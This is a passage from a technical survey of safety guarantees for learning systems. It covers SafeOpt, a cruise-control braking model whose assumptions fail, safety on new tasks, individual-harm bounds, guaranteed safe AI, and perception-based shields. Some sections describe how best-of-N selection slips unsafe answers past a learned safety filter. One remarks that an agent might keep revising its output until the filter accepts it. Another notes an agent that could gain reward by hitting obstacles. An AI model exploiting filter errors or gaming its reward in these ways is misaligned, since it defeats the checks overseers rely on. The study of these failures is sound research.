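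Zhang and colleagues describe this guarantee as free of assumptions, but it avoids only assumptions about the properties of the constraint function. The initial safe set must really be safe, the engineers must fix the number of trials in advance, and each trial must reveal without error whether it was safe. Their second version, for noisy feedback, requires a known limit on the noise and keeps the violation rate below α with probability at least 1 − δ. Neither version limits how severe a violation is, and the permitted violations can all come early. The approach therefore suits tasks where an unsafe trial results only in lost time or a minor repair, which rules out the cruise controller.

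### Constraints that change over time or between patients

SafeOpt, LoSBO and the norm estimates all assume one fixed function. Real constraint functions may change over time, for example as brakes wear, and may differ between machines or patients. Fiedler and colleagues mention automatic tuning of deep brain stimulation as an application of SafeOpt. In medical uses, the function might describe a patient's comfort, and a setting that is comfortable for one patient may harm another.

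Suppose the score of every cruise control setting can change by up to 0.05 per day. Ten days after a score of 1.0 was observed, the guaranteed score at the tested setting has fallen from 0.9 to 0.4. With a slope of at most 2, the certified distance has shrunk from 0.45 to 0.20. After 18 days, the observation no longer certifies the tested setting itself. SafeOpt and LoSBO never remove a setting from the safe set, so to stay safe under drift they would have to recompute the set, weakening the guarantee from each observation as it ages.

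A similar calculation applies to a second car. If its scores can differ from those of the first by up to 0.6, the observation guarantees a score of only 0.3, which certifies a distance of 0.15. Both calculations need a limit on the change or the difference, and we cannot get that limit from tests on the first car. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier method that learns a suitable estimate from similar optimisation problems, but note that the method has no formal safety guarantee.

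The conformal method copes better with drift because its counting argument does not assume that the function stays the same. However, it needs the initial settings to remain safe throughout the run. If the brakes wear so much that even the initial settings become unsafe, returning to them no longer stops the violations.

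## When one model does not fit every environment

Every guarantee covered so far relies on a description of the world fixed in advance, whether equations of motion, a table of possible transitions, a slope bound or a dataset. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) list three assumptions behind the usual verification methods. The first is that the system knows the state of the world in symbolic form, such as the position of every relevant obstacle. The second is that the designer knows beforehand which actions every agent, including other drivers, might take. The third is that the designer has equations accurate enough to predict how those actions affect quantities such as speed and distance.

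The last two assumptions concern the environment model, which can be wrong in several ways. A parameter may have the wrong value, the model may leave something out, or the world may change after the engineers have measured it. A single model may also cover people, machines or tasks that behave differently. The system is more likely to detect some of these failures than others before they do damage.

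### A car with weak brakes

Take the car doing 20 m/s again, with a monitor built for brakes that deliver 6 m/s². Suppose they really deliver 4 m/s² and the gap is 55 m. The monitor permits acceleration because 55 m is more than the 47.0 m it requires. With the true braking figure, the required gap would be

10 + 0.25 + 441/8 = 65.4 m.

After half a second of acceleration, the car is travelling at 21 m/s with 44.75 m left, and it needs 55.1 m to stop. The monitor now permits only braking, but the car still hits the obstacle at √(441 − 2 × 4 × 44.75) = √83, or about 9 m/s. If it had braked immediately, it would have stopped in 50 m.

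When the model does not fit the environment, the safety proof fails at the claim that every certified action preserves the invariant. Fulton and colleagues note more generally that a constraint on actions contains assumptions about the dynamics, often implicit ones, and is wrong if the equations behind it are wrong.

The model monitor can't detect the brake problem in time. While the car accelerates, its speed matches the prediction exactly, so the monitor returns true. The first evidence comes half a second after the car starts braking, when it is moving at 19 m/s instead of the predicted 18 m/s. By then it needs 45.1 m to stop and has 34.75 m left. In Fulton and Platzer's experiments with injected position errors, by contrast, each error showed up in the next observation.

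Braking at the start would have revealed the same fault while the car could still stop. In this example the safe action is also the informative one, but that isn't always true. On the icy grid, a robot that doesn't know which cells are icy can find out only by stepping on them.

A tolerance in the model helps only if it includes the true value. With the earlier tolerance of ±1 m/s², the required gap was 56.6 m, so the car would have braked at a gap of 55 m and stopped in time. At 57 m it would have accelerated and crashed at about 8 m/s. Learning can make such a crash more likely, because a learner rewarded for arriving early tends to accelerate for as long as the monitor allows, and so reaches the gaps where the monitor is wrong.

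### Something the model leaves out

Now suppose the brakes do deliver 6 m/s², but only after a 0.3 s delay during which the car holds its speed. The model has no delay, so it predicts a stopping distance of 36.75 m from 21 m/s. The car actually needs 6.3 + 36.75 = 43.05 m.

An engineer who measures that distance and attributes it to weak brakes would calculate a braking figure of 441/(2 × 43.05) = 5.1 m/s². This figure gives the right stopping distance at 21 m/s, but at 5 m/s it gives 2.4 m when the car needs 3.6 m. The slower the car, the larger the share of the stopping distance that comes from the delay, so no braking figure above zero is low enough for every speed. More data from fast driving would only make the engineer more certain of 5.1 m/s², when the model needs a separate term for the delay.

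The accuracy premise fails here, as it did with the weak brakes. Observation can reveal the delay, but again only once the car brakes.

A model monitor may never detect other omissions, because it compares predictions with observations only for the quantities in the model. If the model describes only the car's speed and its distance from a parked lorry, and a cyclist approaches from the side, both quantities match the predictions until the collision. Fulton and colleagues require a model of the other agents to be complete, even if it leaves their choices open. Testing the model's own variables at runtime cannot show that it is complete.

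### Change after the measurements

The safety proof assumes that the model is accurate at every step, so the model has to stay accurate after certification. Suppose new brakes deliver 6 m/s² of deceleration and lose 0.01 m/s² per day. If the model allows no deviation, the guarantee lapses after one day, but with a tolerance of ±1 m/s² it lasts for 100 days.

On day 101, the brakes deliver 4.99 m/s², just outside the tolerance. If the car brakes every day, an exact monitor detects this at the first use. The error in the stopping distance is then only about 9 cm, even from 21.5 m/s, the highest speed that the tolerance allows after half a second of acceleration. Observation therefore has a good chance of catching slow wear in time, provided that the proof includes some slack and the car uses its brakes often. (Real sensors could not resolve the difference, which is 0.005 m/s after half a second,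 so engineers would have to set the alarm earlier.)

A sudden change gives no such warning. If a brake line starts leaking overnight, the car can't predict today's braking from yesterday's, and it is back in the situation of the 55 m gap. Safety depends on how much the environment can change between two informative observations.

Guarantees that rest on data assume that the samples come from the distribution where the requirement must hold. A change in the environment can break this assumption, and so can a change to the system itself. Fulton and colleagues object to purely statistical safety cases partly because even a slight modification would require certification to start again. They cite the fatal accidents involving the Boeing 737 MAX and an Uber test car in Arizona as evidence that it is dangerous to assume safety survives small modifications. A system that keeps learning modifies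 itself all the time. A verified filter's proof holds for any policy, so it still applies when the policy changes, but the filter is no better protected against changes in the environment.

### Different groups in one dataset

Suppose a service has two groups of users. The first group makes up 95% of users, and 2% of its sessions violate a safety requirement. The second makes up the other 5%, and 22% of its sessions violate it. The average violation rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 22% = 3%.

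The engineers must show that the violation rate is at most 10%. They collect n = 1,000 independent sessions and observe violations in 3% of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives an upper limit that holds with 95% confidence:

0.03 + √(ln(1/0.05) / (2n)) = 0.03 + 0.039 = 6.9%.

The service passes, although the second group's violation rate is more than twice the limit. The calculation correctly bounds the average violation rate for this mixture of users, but it is a mistake to treat that as a bound for each group. If the mixture changes, the bound no longer covers the average either. The average violation rate reaches 10% when the second group makes up 40% of users, and 12% when it makes up half.

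The sample would contain about 50 sessions from the second group, with about 11 violations. If that group's true rate were 10%, that many or more would occur only about 1% of the time. The engineers could therefore detect the problem from the data, but only if they recorded which group each session came from and compared the groups.

Pooling affects physical models too. If 95% of a fleet's cars brake at 6.1 m/s² and 5% at 4 m/s², the average is almost exactly 6 m/s². A model that uses this average overestimates the braking of every car with weak brakes. A model that assumes 4 m/s² covers the whole fleet, but most cars travelling at 20 m/s must then keep about 19 m more distance than they need before they can accelerate.

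### Safe behaviour on new tasks

Users can also give a general-purpose agent tasks that never occurred in training. Agents often carry out a new task, but not safely. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that this is partly inherent to safety, because the relationship between a task and a safe way of doing it is more complicated than the relationship between a task and any way of doing it, safe or not. For instance, moving a drone's destination by one metre hardly changes the straight route, but may switch the best safe route from one side of an obstacle to the other.

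Their theorem concerns a simple linear system whose state x changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ,

where u is the control, w is a disturbance, and A, B and D are matrices (unrelated to the car's acceleration and braking). A task is a matrix Q that sets the penalty for each kind of deviation from zero, and a fixed matrix R sets the penalty for control effort. For each task, the best controller multiplies the state by some matrix K(Q). One version, K_unsafe, maximises the expected reward. The other, K_safe, maximises the reward under the worst disturbance of limited total size, so "safe" here means robust to disturbances.

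Slutzky and colleagues compare the Lipschitz constants of the two mappings, which measure how sharply the best controller can change when the task changes slightly. A mapping with a larger constant is generally harder to learn from examples. They prove that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe).

The norm ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The alignment factor α, between 0 and 1, measures how close A, B and R come to reaching their extreme values in the same direction.

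The fraction in front can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below 1. In one set of experiments, ‖B‖ was 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ was 1 and α was 0.9, which makes the fraction 0.243/‖A‖. If ‖A‖ = 0.05, the safe mapping is at least 4.9 times as steep as the unsafe one. If ‖A‖ = 0.35, the fraction is 0.69, and the theorem doesn't show which mapping is steeper. The proof also requires that ‖A‖ be small enough (below about 0.36 in this example) and that the matrices be symmetric and commute, meaning the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In numerical tests, the safe mapping was consistently steeper, even where the fraction was below 1 or these conditions did not hold.

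The experiments compared agents that learned by imitating a teacher. In each setting, one teacher took safety into account and another ignored it.

- **Linear control.** A neural network learned either the controller matrices themselves or the resulting actions from sampled states.
- **Quadcopter.** A network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to 30 target positions and faced 10 new ones. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another had trained against an adversary that pushed with a force of up to 20% of the quadcopter's weight.
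- **Customer records.** A small language model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, learned to create and update records in a web application. It trained on 24 tasks and faced 6 new ones. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data.

The table shows how far the learners' outputs were from their teachers'. In the first four settings, the error is the squared difference as a percentage of the squared size of the teacher's output. In the last setting, it is the percentage of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's.

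| Setting | Safe teacher, tasks seen in training | Safe teacher, new tasks | Unsafe teacher, tasks seen in training | Unsafe teacher, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, matrices | – | 12.7% | – | 0.14% |
| Linear control, actions | 0.02% | 40.2% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Quadcopter, forbidden cubes | 0.006% | 1.4% | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Quadcopter, disturbances | 0.007% | 1.9% | 0.003% | 0.25% |
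| Customer records | 16.5% | 25.9% | 15.8% | 16.9% |

The learners imitated both kinds of teacher about equally well on familiar tasks, but the safe teacher was much harder to imitate on new ones. In the customer-records setting, the error rose by 9.5 percentage points with the safe teacher and by 1.2 with the unsafe one.

These figures are not violation rates, because a learner can depart from a safe teacher without doing anything dangerous, and even a small departure near a forbidden cube can be a violation. In the customer-records test, the learner had to infer the safety rules from demonstrations. An agent that receives the rules along with the task might do better.

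Slutzky and colleagues studied only safety that an agent learns by imitation, so their result applies to that kind. A filter avoids much of the problem because its safe set depends on the dynamics and the specification, not on the reward. The car needs 47.0 m before it may accelerate, whether its task is to arrive early or to save fuel. But towing a trailer changes the dynamics, so for that task the filter is wrong too.

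### Limits on harm to individuals

Splitting a dataset into groups still leaves averages within each group, so some researchers define safety for the individual. They count a person as harmed if the chosen action leads to a worse outcome than a reference action would have for that person. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) illustrates the difference with four invented patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery for everyone at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but is worse for the patient than medication in half of all cases. Surgery at only the first stage gives a total of 29 and halves the harm rate.

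Nobody can observe harm in this sense, because each patient receives only one of the two treatments. For patients with characteristics x, Li and colleagues estimate the harm rate of action a relative to reference action a′ as

HR = Φ((r(a′) − r(a)) / σ), with σ² = σₐ² + σₐ′² − 2ρσₐσₐ′.

Here r is the average outcome of an action for such patients, σₐ and σₐ′ are the standard deviations of the outcomes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that outcomes are normally distributed. The correlation ρ describes whether patients who do well under one action would also do well under the other.

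The data do not determine ρ. Suppose the new treatment is better by 1 unit on average and both standard deviations are 1. The treatment then harms 16% of patients if ρ = 0.5, 24% if ρ = 0 and 31% if ρ = −1. The harm rate falls to zero as ρ approaches 1. The trial results would be the same in all these cases. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a range of values for ρ.

Their algorithm subtracts β × HR from each recorded outcome and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the adjusted data. The weight β plays the same role as a Lagrange multiplier. They prove that, with enough data, the learned policy's harm is close to that of the best policy for the chosen β. This result does not limit the harm itself, and it assumes that the estimates of HR, including the assumed value of ρ, are accurate.

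The test used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible treatments. A policy that ignored harm had an estimated harm rate of 0.268 and an average outcome of 6.06. Depending on β and ρ, the method reduced the harm rate to between 0.065 and 0.130, with an average outcome between 4.90 and 5.70. The treatments in the records did worse on both measures, with a harm rate of 0.383 and an average outcome of 3.35. The harm rates of the comparison policies are identical for every value of ρ, although the formula implies they should change. The evaluation may therefore have used one fixed correlation throughout. If so, the test shows little about how much the harm estimates depend on the correlation.

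Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, avoid the unknown correlation by allowing for the worst case. Outcomes in their method are either good or bad, and a person is harmed if treatment leads to a bad outcome where no treatment would have led to a good one. The designer chooses a limit α, and the method guarantees that

P(the new person receives the treatment and is harmed by it) ≤ α.

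Suppose 399 people received the treatment in a randomised trial, and a statistical model fitted on other data predicts each person's chance of a good outcome. For each new person, a simple version of the rule counts the treated people who had a bad outcome despite a prediction at least as favourable as the new person's. With α = 2.5%, the rule assigns treatment only if this count is nine or fewer.

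We can show why this works by ranking all 400 people by their outcome under treatment, with bad outcomes first and, among these, the most favourable predictions first. If the new person comes from the same population as the others, they are equally likely to have any rank (leaving ties aside), so their chance of being in the first ten is 10/400 = 2.5%. A new person who would have a bad outcome under treatment is treated only if they are in the first ten. The argument holds even if the prediction model is poor, though the rule may then treat few of the people who would benefit.

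This version is overcautious because it also counts people who would have had a bad outcome even without treatment. The full method also uses data from the untreated group. Harm requires a bad outcome with treatment and a good one without it, so its probability cannot exceed the probability of either outcome. For each type of person, the method uses the lower of the two estimated limits.

Jin and Egami applied the method with a limit of 2.5% to an experiment that used ChatGPT to try to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. The control group had a neutral conversation with ChatGPT. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 out of 100 afterwards, which 27.4% of the treated group and 10.0% of the control group had. Someone is harmed if they would have scored below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. Treating everyone could therefore harm at most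 about 10% of people, since only about that many would have scored below 50 after the neutral conversation.

Jin and Egami report that the method tightly controlled the harm rate in this application, but nobody can count the people who were actually harmed. Their simulations are a better test because they include both outcomes for each person. In them, the method kept the harm rate at about the 10% limit, while three comparison methods far exceeded it.

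The guarantee is still an average over people, even though it defines harm individually. If the method treats 10% of the population, a limit of 2.5% allows it to harm a quarter of those it treats. It could also harm half the members of a group that makes up 5% of the population. The proof also assumes that the new person comes from the same population as the data, so a change in the mixture of users undermines this guarantee, as it did the 6.9% bound.

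### A world model for general-purpose AI

Some researchers want to extend the car's kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out this programme, called guaranteed safe AI, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- A **world model** describes how the AI system's environment behaves, including how the system affects it.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
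- A **verifier** shows that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

The world model, the specification and the verifier together produce a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation. For the car, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is that the gap never reaches zero, and the verifier is the theorem prover.

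The obvious objection is that nobody has an adequate world model for a general-purpose system. Fulton and colleagues, who favour formal verification, acknowledge that even simple control problems often take substantial effort to model. A model of a car or a quadcopter may need 10 to 15 differential equations. They note that tools for much larger systems handle only restricted kinds of dynamics and specifications. An AI system that advises patients or negotiates contracts affects what people believe and decide, and no comparable equations describe those effects.

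*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly addresses this problem in its definition of a world model. Under this definition, the model need not describe the world completely, and the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system operates. It should cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too many possible effects. Designers may also use a set of models, or a probability distribution over models, instead of a single one.

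This answer is convincing for narrow specifications. For example, the rule that an agent must warn the user before saving personal data concerns only the agent's actions and the pages it sees. In the experiment by Slutzky and colleagues, short programs could check all seven rules from the record of the agent's actions, without any model of the customers. Proving in advance that an agent will follow such rules is harder than checking afterwards, but the proof would need similarly limited facts. A rule that no customer may come to harm, however, requires a model of what customers do with the information they receive.

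An overly cautious model rules out useful actions, just as an overly cautious shield does. If the model allows for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, a verifier could hardly certify driving past a busy pavement at normal speed.

A numerical guarantee also has to account for the chance that the world model is wrong. If the verifier limits the probability of a violation to p under an accurate model, and the model is inaccurate with probability q, the overall limit is p + q. With p at one in a million and q at 1%, the overall limit is about 1%, and a better proof would hardly change it. The verifier can calculate p, but q depends on whether the designers have left out something relevant, like the cyclist in the earlier example. Using a set of models lowers q because only one of them has to be accurate, but the designers still have to include an accurate one.

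## When the constraint, the sensing or the safe fallback is wrong

A car whose brakes match the model exactly can still cause harm while meeting its proven safety specification. The rule for the car and the stopped obstacle permits full braking at every moment, including when a lorry is following 10 m behind. Even if the environment model predicts the lorry's motion perfectly, a lorry hitting the car from behind doesn't violate the specification, which only requires the gap in front to stay above zero. In that case the model monitor raises no alarm either, because the collision fits the model.

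Engineers can add the rear gap to the specification once someone thinks of it, but other requirements are hard to write down. No formula separates harmful advice from harmless advice, so developers train a classifier on labelled examples and use its output as the constraint. Mistakes in the labels, or in what the classifier learned from them, become part of the specification.

### Picking the best output that passes a learned test

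Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse a simple system of this kind in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. A language model writes N answers to the same prompt. A learned safety model rejects some of them, and a learned reward model scores the rest. The system returns the accepted answer with the highest score, or nothing if no answer is accepted. They call it *safety hacking* when the safety model accepts the returned answer but the answer violates the true safety criterion. The term doesn't imply intent.

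Suppose 0.5% of answers are unsafe but accepted. The chance that a pool of N answers contains at least one of these is 1 − 0.995ᴺ, which is 39% for 100 answers and 92% for 500. The system picks the accepted answer with the highest score, so it returns an unsafe answer only when one outscores every accepted safe answer. If it picked at random among the accepted answers instead, the risk would equal the unsafe share of those answers, regardless of the pool's size.

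The main theorem turns this into bounds. For any score t, let a be the probability that a single answer is safe, accepted and scored above t, and let b be the same probability for unsafe accepted answers. Then

(1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − b)ᴺ ≤ P(unsafe answer selected) ≤ 1 − (1 − b)ᴺ + (1 − a − b)ᴺ.

The left side is the probability that no safe accepted answer scores above t while at least one unsafe one does. The right side is one minus the probability of the reverse. The same filter can therefore lead to opposite results:

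| Scores of accepted answers | 100 answers | 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every unsafe one outscores every safe one (a = 0, b = 0.5%) | at least 39% | at least 92% |
| 2% of all answers are safe and outscore every unsafe one (a = 2%, b = 0) | at most 13% | at most 0.004% |

A second theorem covers very large pools. The probability of selecting an unsafe answer tends to 1 if there is a score threshold, rising with the size of the pool, above which the expected number of safe answers tends to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. This can happen when the reward model makes larger errors on unsafe answers than on safe ones. In a toy simulation, 1% of outputs were unsafe but accepted, and the random error in their scores was five times that of safe outputs. The share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192.

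An unsafe answer can be selected even when the learned models are accurate on average. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which both models have small average errors, yet choosing from (1/ε) ln(1/δ) answers is enough to select an unsafe one with probability 1 − δ. Here ε is the share of answers that are unsafe but accepted. If ε is 0.5%, choosing from about 600 answers gives a 95% chance of selecting an unsafe one.

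Their test with real language models showed a much milder effect. They took 714 prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests and sampled 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a HarmBench classifier supplied the safety labels treated as ground truth. With one answer per prompt, 9.1% of the returned answers were unsafe. With 256 answers to choose from, the rate rose to 13.4% under one reward model and fell to 6.8% under another, although the candidates, the filter and the safety labels were the same. Cases where no safe answer had passed the filter accounted for only 1.6 percentage points under either reward model. An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones in 11.7% of cases under the first reward model and 5.3% under the second.

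Some of these answers may count as "unsafe" only because two imperfect classifiers disagree. The comparison between reward models is more convincing, since only the ranking changed. The comparison also means a developer can't judge the risk from the filter's error rate alone.

One remedy is to limit how far the selection can depart from a random choice among accepted answers. If κ is the unsafe share of accepted answers, the probability of selecting an unsafe one is at most

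κ + √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ)),

where C measures how strongly the selection concentrates on a few answers. C is 1 for a random choice and 2 for a random choice from the better-scoring half. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the bound is about 11%. That is loose, since choosing from the better half can at most double the unsafe share, to 2%, but it holds for a pool of any size. The remedy cannot remove unsafe answers that the filter has accepted. Under the second reward model, a selection rule of this kind did worse than taking the highest score, with 8.7% unsafe answers against 6.8%.

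The analysis assumes that answers are sampled independently. An agent that keeps revising its output until the filter accepts it might exploit the filter's errors more than independent sampling would, though Wachi and colleagues have not shown this.

### When people disagree about what is unsafe

People who label or compare behaviour have goals of their own, and their answers mix those goals with their views on safety. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to recover the part that everyone shares. Each user looks at pairs of runs and states which one they prefer, without saying why. The method assumes that the reward behind these choices has two parts,

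r(s,a,z) = r_user(s,a,z) + r_share(s,a),

where z stands for the user. The shared part is −K if action a is unsafe in state s, and 0 otherwise.

Their first theorem requires K > 2LM, where L is the number of steps in a run and M is the largest absolute value of r_user. A safe run is worth at least −LM to any user, and an unsafe run is worth at most LM − K, so under this condition every user prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. A single reward model fitted to unlimited data from the whole crowd will then also score every safe run above every unsafe one.

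With runs of 50 steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty K for an unsafe action must be above 100. If K were only 60, a user might value a run with one unsafe action and the maximum personal reward at 50 − 60 = −10, and a safe run with the minimum reward at −50. The user would then choose the unsafe run, and that choice would count in the reward model as evidence for the unsafe behaviour. K must therefore be large enough that nothing a user could gain over a whole run outweighs one unsafe action, so longer runs need a larger penalty.

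The theorem also assumes that users agree on which actions are unsafe. If half of them think it is safe to pass a cyclist with one metre of clearance and half don't, that action has no common penalty. The method can't resolve this disagreement, because it only separates a shared constraint from users' differing goals.

A designer could add the learned reward to the reward for a new task. Lin and Brown show why this works badly. The result depends heavily on the weight given to each reward, and the learned reward also contains the users' personal goals. By their second theorem, a group of users determines the entire learned ranking once its share of the data exceeds

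(n − 1) / (m + n),

where n is the number of possible runs and m is the smallest number of runs that the group ranks between any two runs on which users disagree. With n = 100 and m = 50, the threshold is 66%. The learned reward would then push every new task towards that group's goals.

Their method combines behaviours instead of rewards. A neural network sorts users' comparisons by an inferred variable that stands for the unknown user type, and a policy, or *skill*, is trained for each value of that variable. For a new task, a high-level policy chooses which skill to follow at each step and maximises only the new task's reward. If every skill is optimal for its inferred user type, and therefore safe, the combination is also safe. For imperfect skills, Lin and Brown prove only that the number of violations grows with the imperfection.

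In six simulated control tasks, two versions of the method reduced safety penalties to 2% and 3% of those incurred by a learner that considered only the task. They earned 92% and 93% of the task reward of a comparison method that had access to the true safety rule. When one user type supplied ten times as much data as the others, the averages changed by less than 0.02 on a scale where the comparison method's reward is 1, while adding the rewards together lost at least 0.1.

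But the experimenters simulated the users and built the shared penalty into their preferences. Flipping some preference labels at random made safety worse but hardly changed task performance, so a designer watching only the task reward would not notice the decline in safety. In a small test, an agent choosing between two text responses made no harmful choices, but its reward was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for an agent that ignored safety.

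### Proofs about states, systems that see images

Even a correct specification refers to true positions and speeds, but the system receives pixels. Fulton and colleagues note that a real car has to infer the position of a stop sign from sensor data.

If the true gap is 46 m and the camera reads 48 m, the car's monitor will permit acceleration at 20 m/s, although the proof requires a gap of 47.0 m. If the error is never more than 2 m, engineers can fix this by requiring a reading of at least 49.0 m. A speed error of 1 m/s requires a larger margin, about 4 m, because a car that measures its speed as 20 m/s but is travelling at 21 m/s needs a gap of 51.1 m.

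Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, connect a perception system to a verified monitor in four steps:

1. Before learning starts, they train an object detector on synthetic images, made by pasting pictures of the safety-relevant objects onto a background in different positions and orientations.
2. During learning, the detector converts each camera image into object positions.
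3. A controller monitor from a KeYmaera X proof tests the proposed action using those positions.
4. If the action fails the test, the system replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one.

The learner still receives the whole image, so it can pursue rewards from objects that the detector ignores. The proof assumes that every detected position is within a known distance ε of the true one, and that the designer knows the maximum number of objects. As usual, it also assumes an accurate model, a safe start and an available safe action. The induction is then the same as for the car.

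In four simulated environments, the monitored learner had no violations during training, while the same learning algorithm without the monitor had between 3,733 and 13,983. In one environment, the agent earned reward for clearing up mess, and each obstacle it hit turned into more mess, so it could earn more reward by hitting obstacles. The monitor prevented this. Any loss of reward from monitoring was small, and in the cruise control environment the monitored learner earned nearly twice as much as the unmonitored one.

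The accuracy assumption is harder to meet outside such simple graphics. It has to hold for every image, but a test set can only show how often it holds. A large enough safety margin can allow for a detector that misplaces a pedestrian by two metres, but no margin helps if the detector misses the pedestrian altogether, because the monitor then has no position to check and treats the road as clear. Fulton and colleagues consider it difficult even to define correct vision. They suggest checking properties over time, such as that objects do not vanish from one moment to the next.

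Later work replaces the fixed error bound with a probability. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to make the perception network output a set of possible states instead of a single one. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. In a case study of an aeroplane that steers along a taxiway by camera, this shield could reduce the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with one that used a single estimate.

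Like the average violation rate for a mixture of users, the 99% holds only for the mixture of images used for calibration. The shield can change that mixture because it changes which states the aeroplane visits. Suppose the set contains the true state for 99.9% of images near the centre line but only 80% near the edge. If 5% of calibration images come from the edge, the average is 98.9%. If a policy spends half its time near the edge, the average falls to 90%, even if the camera and the taxiway stay the same.

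Perception error often depends on the state, so Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, let the error bound vary with the state. This gave tighter guarantees in a simulated car task. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the same reason for varying the bound.

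In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) address the change in visited states by estimating, for each true state, how often the perception system produces each possible reading. These rates do not depend on how often the agent visits the state, so a new policy does not change them. Because the labelled data are limited, they estimate each rate as an interval. With no misreadings in 300 images of a state, the standard 95% upper limit on the misreading rate is 1.0%. With no misreadings in 30 images, it is 9.5%, so the states rarest in the data get the widest intervals.

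At runtime, the shield tracks every probability distribution over true states that is consistent with the intervals and with the actions and readings so far. It permits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability β under all of these distributions. For example, steering right might be safe only if the aeroplane is left of the centre line. If the probability of that is between 90% and 97%, the shield permits steering right with β = 0.9 but forbids it with β = 0.95.

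The resulting guarantee covers a limited number of steps and assumes known dynamics. It also requires the true rates during use to lie within the intervals, which rain on the lens could prevent. Scarbro and Mangal tested the approach on four case studies, where their shield and its variants improved safety over earlier methods. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version based on sampling could handle larger models but has no such guarantee.

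### Safe starts and empty action sets

The assumptions of a safe start and an available safe action can also fail, even with perfect sensing. When an engineer tunes a controller with SafeOpt, the initial safe set serves as the safe start.

Even if a monitor always permits at least one action, the system can start in a state where no action is safe. The car's monitor permits braking when the car is 20 m from an obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, but the car still hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. The system must therefore check that the invariant holds before it takes over control from a human driver.

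The opposite problem is a state with no permitted action, which can arise when a shield checks too short a time ahead. For example, a shield for the car might forbid only actions that lead to a collision within the next half-second. At 20 m/s with a gap of 15 m, it permits the car to accelerate, because the car would travel only 10.25 m in that time. The car is then moving at 21 m/s with 4.75 m left. Even under full braking it would travel 9.75 m in the next half-second, so the shield has no safe action to substitute and the car crashes. The invariant prevents this because it covers the entire stopping distance.

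Uncertain perception can also leave the set of safe actions empty. For example, an aeroplane may be at either the left or the right edge of a taxiway. If only a right turn is safe at the left edge and only a left turn is safe at the right edge, no action is safe in both cases.

Scarbro and colleagues examine a designer's choice between two kinds of shield. Some earlier shields compare each action with the safest one available, so they always permit at least one action. In a state where even the safest action has a 30% chance of leading to a violation, such a shield still permits that action. An *absolute* shield permits only actions whose risk is at most λ, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. With λ = 5%, it permits no action in that state, which Scarbro and colleagues call *stuck*.

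The stricter rule allows a guarantee for the whole run. If the agent sees the true state, starts safely and never gets stuck, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ.

Even when λ is small, this bound grows quickly with the number of steps. After 100 steps, it is 63% for λ = 1% and 9.5% for λ = 0.1%. Looking further ahead does not improve the bound, though it can make stuck states rarer in a particular system. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck system should abort or return control to a person. An aeroplane on a taxiway can abort by stopping, if it can still stop safely.

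### Abstaining as the fallback

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a setting where abstaining is always safe. In each of T rounds, the agent receives an input x and either follows an existing policy (*commits*) or *abstains* and receives a reward of 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The existing policy works well on familiar inputs, and an input's distance from the origin, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. *Regret* is the total reward of the best choices minus that of the agent's choices.

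Two impossibility results show what caution can and can't achieve. The first assumes that extreme inputs are common enough to make the average distance from the origin, ‖x‖, infinite. If the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖, an agent that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret.

In the second case, every input is at distance T. Committing might earn 1 each time or lose LT − 1, and the agent cannot find out which without trying. A wrong attempt loses about LT, and never trying may forgo a total of T. Either way, expected regret can grow in proportion to T, so the agent does not learn to do well on average.

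The algorithm abstains on every input farther than about ln T from the origin. It divides the region inside that radius into small cubes and commits in each cube until the results show that committing there loses reward on average, after which it abstains there. For T = 500,000, the radius is about 13, so with L = 1 no single commitment can lose much more than 13, apart from noise in the observed reward.

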